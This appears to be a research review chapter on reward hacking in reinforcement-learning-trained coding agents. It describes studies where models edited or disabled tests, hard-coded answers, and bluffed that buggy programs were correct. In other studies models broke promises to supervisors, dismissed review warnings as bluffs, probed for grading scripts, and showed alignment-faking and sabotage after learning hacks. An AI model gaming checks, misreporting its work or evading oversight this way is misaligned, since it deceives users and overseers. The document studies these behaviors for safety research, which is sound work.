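Published recipes for long-horizon agents differ too much for "KL-anchored" to describe them all. Pu and colleagues keep the base model as a fixed reference, as the term suggests. *KLong* uses a moving reference. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the KL penalty's coefficient, β, to zero and says it follows other recent work in doing so. The travel-planning agents described earlier also trained without a penalty. These are research recipes, and the leading companies may use other settings for their own agents.

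The label is accurate for an agent whose reference model stays fixed and whose effective β is large enough to outweigh the reward. The experiments above suggest that such a strong penalty also prevents much of the improvement developers want, so they have good reason to avoid it. Most of these agents learn from their own attempts, or from those of a slightly older copy, which favors solutions near the current policy and makes wholesale forgetting less likely. But after thousands of updates, the current policy may already complete long tasks that the base model would almost never complete, and without a fixed reference, nothing in the objective pulls it back toward the base model.

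## Whether coding agents learn to cheat from reward or from pretraining

When nothing keeps a policy close to its base model, its behavior depends heavily on what the grader rewards, and code graders are easy to satisfy without solving the task. A test suite covers only some inputs, so an agent can pass by hard-coding the expected answers. Agents also tend to have the same access as a human programmer, including permission to edit files, so they may be able to tamper with the tests.

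Pretraining text includes much about how testing tools work, so a model may know how to defeat a test long before it has any tendency to do so. If reinforcement learning only reweights behaviors the model already has, an agent that cheats after this training should have cheated occasionally before it, and removing those early cases should prevent the habit. If reward can produce new strategies, cheating should also appear in models that never cheated before reinforcement learning.

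### A puzzle with an editable test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which cheating is easy to measure. The model receives an arithmetic puzzle and its test as two program files. Given the numbers 2, 5 and 8 and a target of 42, it should write 5 × 8 + 2. But it can edit both files, so it could instead change the target or make the test accept anything. In training, the model receives a proxy reward of 1 whenever the test passes, plus a small score for format. The researchers also compute a true reward, which is 1 only if the answer solves the original puzzle, but they don't use it in training. They can then identify hacks without guessing at the model's intentions, by counting the attempts that earn the proxy reward but not the true one.

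They first applied GRPO directly to eight existing models. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at solving the puzzles instead, even though editing a file would have earned full reward every time.

Khalifa and colleagues then added a step before GRPO that many developers use, fine-tuning the models on solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. They kept the roughly 15,600 solutions that passed the test, of which fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) were hacks. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. Within about 100 steps of GRPO, several had started, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended up hacking in more than 96% of attempts. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout.

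The best evidence about the cause is a control run in which the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model learned to solve about 78% of the puzzles legitimately. The reward was the same in both runs, so the difference came from the examples. When about one training example in 80 contained the hack, reinforcement learning made hacking nearly universal, as the reweighting view predicts. In smaller datasets of 2,000 examples, three small models also began hacking sooner when hacks made up 10% or 20% of the data than when they made up 5%.

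The two models that hacked without any examples are harder to classify. Training used 32 puzzles per step, so even with a single attempt at each, a hack that occurs once in a thousand attempts has a 96% chance of turning up within 100 steps. An ordinary evaluation would likely miss a hack that rare, so its appearance during training doesn't show that the model discovered it there. The hack was also simple. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct made one small edit, changing the target to match an expression it could already compute.

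All of that model's hacks took this form. Nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacks instead disabled the test, as some of o4-mini's examples had done. So the examples seem to have taught both a tendency to cheat and a particular way of doing it, though the two models also differ in size.

### Known loopholes and very hard problems

Many of the models in Countdown-Code could earn reward without cheating. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when honest work rarely succeeds. They trained four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters for 500 GRPO steps on 1,461 programming competition problems chosen for their difficulty.

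The reward came from a lenient evaluator, a standard testing tool that also ran files the model had submitted, so a submission could interfere with how the tool ran the tests, compared answers or reported results. A strict evaluator, which had no effect on the reward, ran each solution in isolation and compared its output with the expected text. A submission counted as a confirmed hack only if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the lenient evaluator and failed the strict one. Later in the study, the researchers checked 400 confirmed hacks by hand and agreed with every label.

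The models learned about the tricks in one of two ways. In the prompted setting, the system prompt described the tricks. In the document setting, the models were trained on synthetic documents about the testing environment before reinforcement learning, and the prompt during reinforcement learning did not mention hacking.

| | Knowledge from the prompt | Knowledge from documents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Instruction-tuned model | Pretrained model, then documents and ordinary instruction tuning |
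| KL penalty | None | 0.01, relative to the model before reinforcement learning |
| Attempts per problem | 16 | 32 |
| Lenient pass rate | Rose in all four models | Rose in all four models |
| Strict pass rate | Stayed near zero | Stayed below the lenient rate |

In the prompted setting, the researchers also varied what the prompt said about the tricks, from asking the model to use them to saying that only dangerously misaligned AIs would. Prompts that prohibited the tricks delayed hacking and reduced it somewhat but did not prevent it. In the document setting, known tricks explained most of the gap between the two evaluators. The Qwen models sometimes passed the strict evaluator, but mainly by hard-coding answers to the test cases, which were the same for both evaluators, so even the strict pass rate overstates how often they wrote correct software.

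These experiments can't show whether reward alone leads models to discover hacks, because the researchers supplied the knowledge. They do show that documents describing testing tools can be enough for reward to then make hacking the model's usual behavior. Both stages seem necessary, because other agents produced almost no hacks when given code from a model that had either only read the documents or only undergone reinforcement learning. This evidence is indirect, since it depends on what the other agents copied.

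The two settings also differ in too many ways to compare prompted and document-trained knowledge cleanly. But hacking spread in the document setting despite a fixed KL penalty. The earlier formula for the optimal policy suggests this happened because the problems were so hard that there were few honest solutions to compete with the hacks. These results are probably close to a worst case.

The dominant trick depended on the model. All four models went through the same recipe, but Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B ended up mostly using one trick, and the larger Qwen model another. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that the same reward can amplify different formats in different pretrained models.

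### Proofs of weak specifications

One response to weak tests is to require a proof, which covers every possible input. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT master's thesis, Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks a program against a formal specification. An attempt received a reward of 1 if it passed verification, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if it changed the specification or switched off verification. Training used no KL penalty. The average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 after 430 steps. By step 500 it had fallen to 0.539, although the reward on training tasks had reached 0.752.

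Because compiling alone earned partial credit, the starting reward of 0.022 could mean either that 2.2% of attempts passed verification or that 22% compiled and none passed. In both cases, some of the model's early attempts earned reward that training could reinforce.

Tan then read the model's logged attempts at five held-out tasks and found that some attempts had succeeded without the model solving the problem itself. The specification for one packing puzzle required only that the answer not be negative, so the model returned zero. Another specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. The checks against cheating could not catch either case because the model had not changed the specification.

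"Cheating" is a strong word for this, since a good programmer would also call a function that already does the job, and the fault lies mostly with the specifications. The solutions are very short programs of a kind that any coding model can write, and the model's logged answers converged early on such templates. This fits the view that reinforcement learning amplified something the model could already do much better than the view that it led the model to discover something new.

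Tan filtered out bad tasks by having a language model rate each one, and kept the nontrivial ones whose specifications were faithful and gave little away. Only 196 of 677 tasks from the original source passed. On a filtered set drawn from a wider range of sources, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. Much of the original gain may have come from weak specifications, but the filter also removed easy tasks, and Tan changed the output format, so the difference between the runs doesn't measure how much hacking there was.

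### When a shortcut beats honest work

Whether reward favors a shortcut depends on how often honest work succeeds and what each pays. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, turn this into a simple rule. Suppose a model must say whether a program is correct. It can call the program buggy and give an input on which it fails, which a checker can confirm. It can also call the program correct, which no test can confirm. Let the reward be r for a valid counterexample and b for any answer of "correct". On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b, while an honest attempt earns r with probability p. To a first approximation, GRPO makes honesty more common when

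p × r / b > 1

If honest attempts succeed 70% of the time and r is 1, a reward of 0.6 for bluffing gives a ratio of 1.17, so training should favor honesty. Raising the reward for bluffing to 0.8 lowers the ratio to 0.88, and training should then favor bluffing.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven conditions, using small models on logic puzzles, code and grade-school math. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in bluffing. Some runs slightly below 1 stayed honest because the model got better at honest attempts before bluffing took over. In control runs, honest attempts were rewarded at random, with the same average reward at the start, so the model could not earn more by getting better at them. Every control run with a ratio below 1 ended in bluffing.

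The full rule replaces the 1 with 1 + κ. The κ term is needed because rewarding the model for calling correct programs correct also pushes it to call buggy ones correct. This effect weakens as training proceeds, so a run just above the threshold can drift toward bluffing before it recovers. Rewarding honesty too heavily also causes errors. At a ratio of 3, two code models called about half of all correct programs buggy.

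The rule is usable, but it doesn't favor honesty in ordinary coding. A test suite that is fooled by a hack rewards it as much as a real repair, so r and b are equal and the condition becomes p > 1, which can't be met. If a hack always works and honest attempts sometimes fail, reward will favor the hack once the model samples both. If the grader catches a share d of hacks and gives them no reward, the average reward for a hack is 1 − d, and reward should favor honest work when p > 1 − d. For a problem that the model solves honestly 30% of the time, the grader would have to catch more than 70% of hacks.

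Khalifa and colleagues' results are consistent with this reasoning. They deducted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward when a hack was detected. All three deductions kept hacking below 20%, and the larger ones worked better.

The rule also can't predict whether a model will find a hack. As in the *Physics of RL* equations, the push toward the higher-reward strategy is weak while that strategy is rare. In Bottman and Oblomkov's version, it is about 250 times weaker when hacks make up 0.1% of attempts than when they make up half. This may explain why six of the eight models in Countdown-Code kept solving puzzles honestly when hacking would have earned more reward. A few bad examples can therefore matter a lot. If they raise the share of hacks from 0.1% to 1.2%, the push becomes about 12 times stronger.

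### Cheating rates in current models

Evaluations of released models show how common cheating is now, but they provide less evidence about where it came from. The security startup Gray Swan runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes how often 20 models cheated on ordinary agent tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and that the seven lowest were all for OpenAI and Anthropic models.

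Developers typically use reinforcement learning to train agents like these, so the low rates suggest that such training doesn't always lead to frequent cheating. Rates also vary among models from the same developer. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, both far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scores don't show which choices made the difference. A low rate could come from graders that are harder to fool, cleaner examples, less reinforcement learning on code, or safety training that suppressed a habit learned from reward. It could also come partly from models recognizing a safety test, although Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data.

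The average also doesn't show how cheating is distributed across scenarios. A model that always cheats in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 8%, and so does a model that cheats 8% of the time in every scenario. The first pattern would suggest a couple of specific triggers, and the second a weak general tendency. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broad enough to include bad conduct that need not involve fooling a grader. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was still using.

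Agents seem to cheat more on harder tasks. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluation organization METR assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's online summary of the findings, also titled *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. This figure leaves out failed runs, so it isn't comparable with Gray Swan's. An agent that succeeded honestly in 21% of its runs and by cheating in 4% would have cheated in 16% of its successful runs.

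A comparison of two related models comes closer to isolating the effect of reward. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on data-processing and programming tasks that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%, the highest rate of the 13. The two share an architecture and pretraining, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. With about 180 tasks per model, those rates would mean roughly 1 shortcut for V3 and 25 for R1-Zero, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

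But R1-Zero may have learned to take shortcuts from reward, or V3's fine-tuning may have removed a tendency that both models inherited from pretraining. Testing the shared pretrained model would help distinguish these two explanations for the gap, though it might struggle to complete the tasks at all without further training.

### Narrow habit or flexible aim

The hacks that small models learn look fairly rote within their training task. Hu and colleagues report that Gemma-3-12B's entire solution was usually a single command that interfered with the test run. The model also wrote reasoning before its code, and in the document setting that reasoning almost never revealed the hack. Hu and colleagues call this hiding. It could be concealment, but the model could equally have learned to write ordinary-looking reasoning and, separately, to write the hack, since the reward required only that the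 reasoning be present.

Khalifa and colleagues found signs that the cheating extended beyond the puzzles when they tested their models on HumanEval, OpenAI's set of Python problems. They showed each model a few of the test cases and had another model judge whether the solutions that passed were genuine. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the puzzles, the share of passing solutions that cheated rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3% after fine-tuning and rose to 17% only after reinforcement learning.

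The share would also rise if a model simply became worse at honest programming, but for this to explain the whole rise for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, its honest passes would have had to fall by about 94%. The models also cheated differently on HumanEval, where they copied answers from the visible test cases into their code. On the puzzles, they had mostly overridden the test. Penalizing hacks on the puzzles also reduced cheating on HumanEval, from 38% to 15% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The two kinds of cheating therefore seem to share a cause, perhaps a general preference for the easiest answer that passes. This meets the first mark of a goal-like disposition, which is that it holds across settings, although both settings involve short Python tasks.

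The other marks are finding new means when blocked and overriding instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges under three prompts. When the prompt didn't warn against cheating, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs, for example by looking up published solutions. Under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviors and threatened automatic failure, they still cheated in 8.5%. Eight models passed at least one challenge by cheating under that prompt, overriding a clear instruction. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also reports that agents sometimes ignore such instructions even while referring to them in their reasoning.

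Cheating in Kouremetis's study also shifted from web searches toward probing the testing infrastructure. Models may have switched methods, but probing's share of the cheating would also have risen without any switching if the warning stopped most of the web searches and had less effect on models that were already probing.

Closing a loophole is a better test than forbidding it. Thaman made the test environments harder to exploit, for example by removing files that contained the answers. The exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, and the agents completed just as many tasks. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had copied the answers from a file it was not meant to use, but solved the same task honestly once the file was removed. The agents mostly didn't look for another way to cheat, though we would expect them to if they had been aiming to cheat or had no other way to finish.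 Their behavior suggests they were aiming to complete the task and took shortcuts when these were available. Thaman also found that models with almost no exploits on the standard tasks had more on harder versions, so the same aim may lead to more cheating when agents can't complete the task honestly.

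## Whether reward training makes models pursue what the grader rewards

Thaman's agents seemed to be trying to complete the task, but "complete" could mean that the user gets what they asked for or that the grader accepts the result. Since the same action usually achieves both, a useful test needs a case where the model believes the grader rewards something other than what the user or developer wants.

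### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such cases by changing what models believed. The article is OpenAI's summary of a joint project with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The full paper is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers.

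The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of synthetic memos, articles and blog posts that presented a false claim as true. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test. The documents described what graders and people prefer but never how AI models behave, so the models had no examples of AI behavior to imitate.

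A single new belief turned out to be hard to interpret. In one early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about a fictional EU law requiring list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. It concluded that leadership would want to follow the law, and wrote comprehensions. A model that learns what the grader likes could similarly assume that users like it too. The researchers therefore set the grader against a second party. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops, and another copy learned the reverse. Both then did the same programming tasks:

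grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second copy

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 40%, the score is 30 points in the grader's favor. A model that wrote comprehensions out of habit would use them equally often in both copies and score zero. A model that gave the grader and users equal weight would also score zero, because the score measures the grader's influence relative to the users'. A model that gave users more weight would score below zero.

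The researchers combined results from different tasks using log-odds, which give more weight to changes near 0% or 100%. A rise from 95% to 99% counts about ten times as much as one from 50% to 54%. They also repeated the test with two other choices of coding style, and with OpenAI's leadership and the EU law in place of users.

### The gap over an o3 training run

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3, all without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever party the grader was paired with. Gaps between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less, so the late checkpoint had not simply become more responsive to anyone the documents described.

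The gap clearly grew on short Python tasks, but growth was much less certain on 133 programming exercises that the model worked through as an agent, for which the estimated probability that the gap had grown was between 60% and 81%, depending on the opposing party. These estimates leave out variation between fine-tuning runs, because the researchers trained only one copy for each setting. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates stayed between 82% and 88%, but the five runs shared most of their documents.

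The models also rarely weighed both sides. When asked directly, every checkpoint could usually recall what each party preferred, but while programming, the checkpoints almost never mentioned the preferences of users or leadership. The late checkpoint generally mentioned the grader's preferences more often than the early one did. The gap may therefore grow because the model thinks of the grader more often, not because it considers both parties and picks the grader. The gap still grew among answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, but on ten of the evaluations, these made up at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers.

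Thinking about the grader without a cue is already a large part of reward-seeking, but it is weaker evidence that the model would knowingly act against a user's wishes.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

A further experiment made the conflict explicit. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and leadership that demands honesty, and another set described the reverse. In the test, the model needed a restricted tool to finish a programming task, but it could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often it made the promise and broke it:

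| o3 checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the model's belief about what the grader rewards multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little. This suggests that the model already acted as though finishing was what counted.

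When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewards honesty, it broke fewer promises than the early one, even though its documents also described leadership as wanting the task done. A more reward-seeking model can therefore look more honest if it expects a grader to reward honesty, which makes good results on honesty tests hard to interpret.

The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. But the honesty experiments tested only the grader against leadership. Without a pair that left out the grader, we can't tell how much of the change came from the late checkpoint responding more strongly to documents of this kind. The documents also described situations much like the promise test, so the effect might be smaller in less familiar situations.

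### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research supplied two models that it had trained to cheat on programming tasks. One started from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and the other from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The reward depended on unit tests, with no scoring of individual steps, and both models learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues then measured how strongly each model followed the grader's preference for comprehensions or loops, averaged over the three opposing parties:

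| Model | Grader gap before training to cheat | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned the exploits that these models had learned. A habit of editing test files would not make a model respond to whether a grader likes loops, so the gpt-oss result is hard to explain by narrow habits alone. The smaller change in Kimi is consistent with Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the training less. It may also have been smaller because the documents were about OpenAI's graders and leadership, and Kimi is not an OpenAI model.

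These two models provide the most direct evidence here about outcome rewards, since the researchers could compare each one with the model it came from. But they did not compare either model with a copy given the same amount of training on tamper-resistant tests, so the increase might come from outcome reward in general or only from reward for cheating.

The original gpt-oss model already favored the grader by 33 points. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning before release, and even the earliest o3 checkpoint came from partway through a reinforcement learning run. Højmark and colleagues do not report this measurement for a model that had only been pretrained, so their results show that reward can strengthen this sensitivity but not whether reward created it.

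### What the gap measures

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three more versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader, for example, favored it over users by 81 points. But on the three other evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader.

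The researchers attribute this failure to the original model's preference for the grader and to weak training. This is plausible because the training did shift the gap toward users. All three versions had also learned from reasoning that openly expressed a wish to please one party. A motive that develops through reward may be less explicit and harder to detect.

Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the preferences in the prompt, which takes fewer resources than the document method. Both o3 checkpoints followed the grader, but the late one did not do so consistently more than the early one. The researchers conclude that the prompt method fails to rank the checkpoints, partly because it doesn't show the increase they expected and had found with the document method. This argument is somewhat circular, because both methods were meant to test whether there was an increase.

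The researchers have independent evidence that the prompt method is unstable. With the preferences in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favored the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons. After they added a short label hinting at a "subtle bug", the results of the same comparisons were −9 and −5. But the document method also took a lot of adjustment, and the researchers say that a low score on a new model could mean either that the model seeks reward very little or that the documents were poor.

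In the comments on the forum version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one reader pointed out that the study examined only behavior and suggested looking inside the models for representations of graders. The reader's leading hypothesis was that models learn about tests and evaluators in pretraining, and that reward then strengthens these concepts, rather than particular actions, whenever they help. Another reader asked whether the method works only because nobody has yet trained models to be suspicious of their training documents. One of the researchers replied that fake documents may well stop working on more capable models.

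### Reasoning about graders during training

The models' written reasoning shows a similar trend. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied part of the same o3 run. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in the prompt. For example, a model fixing a program might consider whether hidden tests will run after it submits its work.

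On tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), the share of responses in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment environments. On tests of engineering ability, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming, the broader category that includes these remarks, increased on both kinds of test.

In the test about falsifying reports, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning per response stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase. Incentives also mattered. In one test, remarks about being evaluated became more common over training when the researchers told the model that a high score on a set of questions would block its deployment, but not when a low score would block it. A general habit of commenting on tests would probably have appeared in both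 versions.

More reasoning about graders did not necessarily mean worse behavior. In one environment, the model filled in a private survey about the powers it wanted and then had to give a copy to a safety board. Over training, it reasoned more about oversight and about what would earn reward. The rate of misaligned actions, such as giving the board a falsified copy, fluctuated but showed no significant net change. We therefore can't use the amount of such reasoning to predict how often a model will misbehave. The result is not reassuring about the model's honesty, though, because the rate was high from the start.

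Schoen and Nitishinskaya also report that successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training environments during this part of the run, so thoughts about graders can apparently become more common without much cheating. Training could have reinforced these thoughts because they helped the model guess what hidden tests would check, or just because they accompanied careful work.

The researchers interpret the reasoning cautiously. They say that metagaming is not harmful in itself and that the model is sometimes wrong about what a test rewards. In some transcripts, they could not tell whether the model believed it was in training or in an evaluation. One of them later added that a single chain of reasoning often fits several incompatible explanations of the final action, and that very simple programming tasks produced almost no metagaming.

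### A reward hint against an instruction

Højmark and colleagues describe a version of a toy environment from the same research in which the user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. In their example, a late o3 checkpoint reasons that it should satisfy the grader and answers 4.

In a longer series of these tests, the late checkpoint consistently followed the hint more often than the early one, no matter how the researchers worded the instructions. It did so even when they wrote the hint in a notoriously unreadable programming language that it had to decode by reasoning alone. Telling it that using the hint would be misaligned reduced the behavior but didn't eliminate it. A warning that humans would review the reasoning behind any answer that used the hint didn't eliminate it either. The model often decided that the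 warning was a bluff.

The persistence is striking, but the task is very artificial. With so little else in the prompt, a model might reasonably treat the hint as the point of the exercise. That explanation is weaker when the instructions forbid using the hint. The trend doesn't hold in every test of this kind. Højmark and colleagues ran five other tests that stated or hid a grader's preference in the model's surroundings, including a version of the number task. The early checkpoint was more reward-seeking on two, the late checkpoint on two, and they tied on the fifth.

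### Ordinary test-taking

One critic, in a long online exchange with one of the researchers, reads the metagaming transcripts as ordinary test-taking. The critic argues that any capable language model has to guess where its prompt came from and what the writer had in mind, and that its guesses will be strange when the prompt is strange. In one published transcript, the model answers a question about whether that same question was part of its developers' oversight, which it could hardly do without thinking about oversight. On this reading, the researchers are faulting the model for not ignoring something it knew.

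The researcher replied that this transcript was an unusually confusing case, included to show how tangled the reasoning can get. In clearer examples, the model considers whether a monitor would catch it breaking a rule even though nothing in the task mentions monitoring. The researcher also agreed that metagaming needs a tighter definition.

The critic's objection is a good reason not to treat metagaming as a sign of bad motives. A student who wonders what the examiner wants may simply be trying to understand the question. The objection is weaker against the belief experiments, which don't depend on interpreting transcripts, and the critic accepts that models adapt to what they believe the grader rewards.

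How much of models' everyday misbehavior has this cause is still disputed. The critic distinguishes reflexes instilled by reward from flexible pursuit of reward, and finds that most problems in daily use look like reflexes. For example, a Claude model that exaggerates its success will readily agree that the user dislikes this, then keep doing it. A model that was trying to please the user, or a judge acting for the user, should stop. This evidence is anecdotal, but it points to a gap in the experiments, which deliberately used situations where beliefs about the grader could affect behavior.

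### Grader awareness that models don't write down

If models think about graders without writing it down, transcripts will understate how often they do it. Anthropic looked for such thoughts in its models' internal activity and reported the results in system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's testing. According to Højmark and colleagues, the card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

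Digital Applied (2026), summarizing the card for Claude Fable 5, reports grader awareness of about 24% in coding environments where the risk of grader hacking was high. In 6%, the model was actively trying to exploit the grader. The 24% covers only high-risk environments, so the increase from the older model's 5% doesn't show that Claude Fable 5 is more aware of graders.

The Fable 5 card, as quoted by a commenter under the forum version of Højmark and colleagues' paper, also describes an experiment on whether this awareness affects behavior. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being graded, its reward declined, and so did several behaviors that graders encourage. Grader awareness therefore caused some of the model's behavior. But the effects were mostly on style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no large increase in misaligned behavior. Most of the time, the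 awareness seemed to be a passive belief that someone would grade the work.

Anthropic found these representations mainly with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. Simpler probes gave similar results, but another standard method detected no grader awareness. The representations were less active in deployment than in the relevant training environments. When Anthropic made the training environments look more like deployment, some of the model's coding habits changed considerably but grader awareness fell only modestly, so those habits must have had other causes too.

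*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, warns that the evaluators in that card came largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Højmark and colleagues treat both cards' findings as consistent with their own but not as measurements of reward-seeking, because a model can know that it is being graded without that knowledge determining its behavior.

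### Which marks of a goal the evidence meets

The disposition to follow the grader partly meets the first criterion, which is that it holds across settings. In the o3 run, it affected both coding style and honesty. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests also affected its unrelated style choices. But the increase in this disposition was uncertain on some coding evaluations, and most of the tasks were short.

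The evidence for the second mark, finding new means when blocked, is suggestive. When a model's beliefs about the grader changed, it chose a different action without receiving any new rewards. Kenton and colleagues require this flexibility of an agent, and rote habits lack it. But both actions were equally easy, and no one blocked the model's usual way of earning reward to see whether it would look for another.

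Some models do try to find out what the grader rewards. On tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints searched for grading scripts or similar files in roughly a quarter to a third of attempts. Højmark and colleagues also cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. Both behaviors are new ways to get a higher score, but a model whose goal is to have the task count as finished could also use them.

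The third mark, overriding conflicting instructions, has the strongest support. The late o3 checkpoint gave an even number to a user who asked for an odd one, and it broke explicit promises when it predicted the grader would reward finishing. However, the checkpoints tested had no safety training, and each conflict involved a brief task with an immediate choice.

The disposition is therefore more goal-like than a fixed habit of cheating, but these tests don't identify the goal. A model that wants approval for its own sake and a model that wants approval only to avoid being retrained would both follow the grader and have a large grader gap.

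## Whether trained dispositions survive later training and new situations

Two goals can produce the same behavior in every test so far and different behavior in a new situation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs through a level to reach a coin. Only the coin earned reward, but during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. It still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, so it had kept its skills but was not using them to reach the coin.

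Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in an unfamiliar setting but pursues something other than what its reward measured. In one game, getting the coin and running right earned the same reward during training, so the reward did not distinguish between them. The agent learned to run right, apparently because that was easier. In another game, agents that earned reward only for opening chests went out of their way to collect keys they didn't need, much like the language model that Arghal and colleagues tested in mazes.

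An agent's score alone may not show whether it learned the intended goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, a program that moved right and jumped at random got the coin 55.5% of the time just by running into it, while the trained agent got it about 59% of the time.

Even describing the agent's goal as "run right" may make the agent sound more unified than it was. It had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues tested the agent in levels where it could pass through the end wall. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the actor continued through it all 114 times. The two parts had learned from the same reward to favor different things. GRPO has no critic, so this particular split may not occur in language models trained with it.

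Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. We can therefore infer an agent's goal from its behavior only if we have seen it in cases where the plausible goals conflict. For a coding agent, the plausible goals include helping the user, passing the tests and satisfying the grader. Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model can read what its developers want, but knowing the intended goal doesn't guarantee that it will pursue it.

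### From hacked tests to sabotage

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied how far a habit of cheating can spread. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one kind of misbehavior makes it misbehave in unrelated settings, as in the insecure-code experiments described earlier. The researchers taught a pretrained model about several hacks, either in its prompt or through further training on synthetic documents. One hack ended the program before any test ran, another made every comparison come out equal, and another changed the testing tool's report to "passed". They then trained the model with reinforcement learning in coding environments that were vulnerable to these hacks and had been used for Anthropic's real models.

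At about the same point in training that the model learned to hack, it began to misbehave in other ways that the reward had not covered. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to share its developers' aims. When it worked on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

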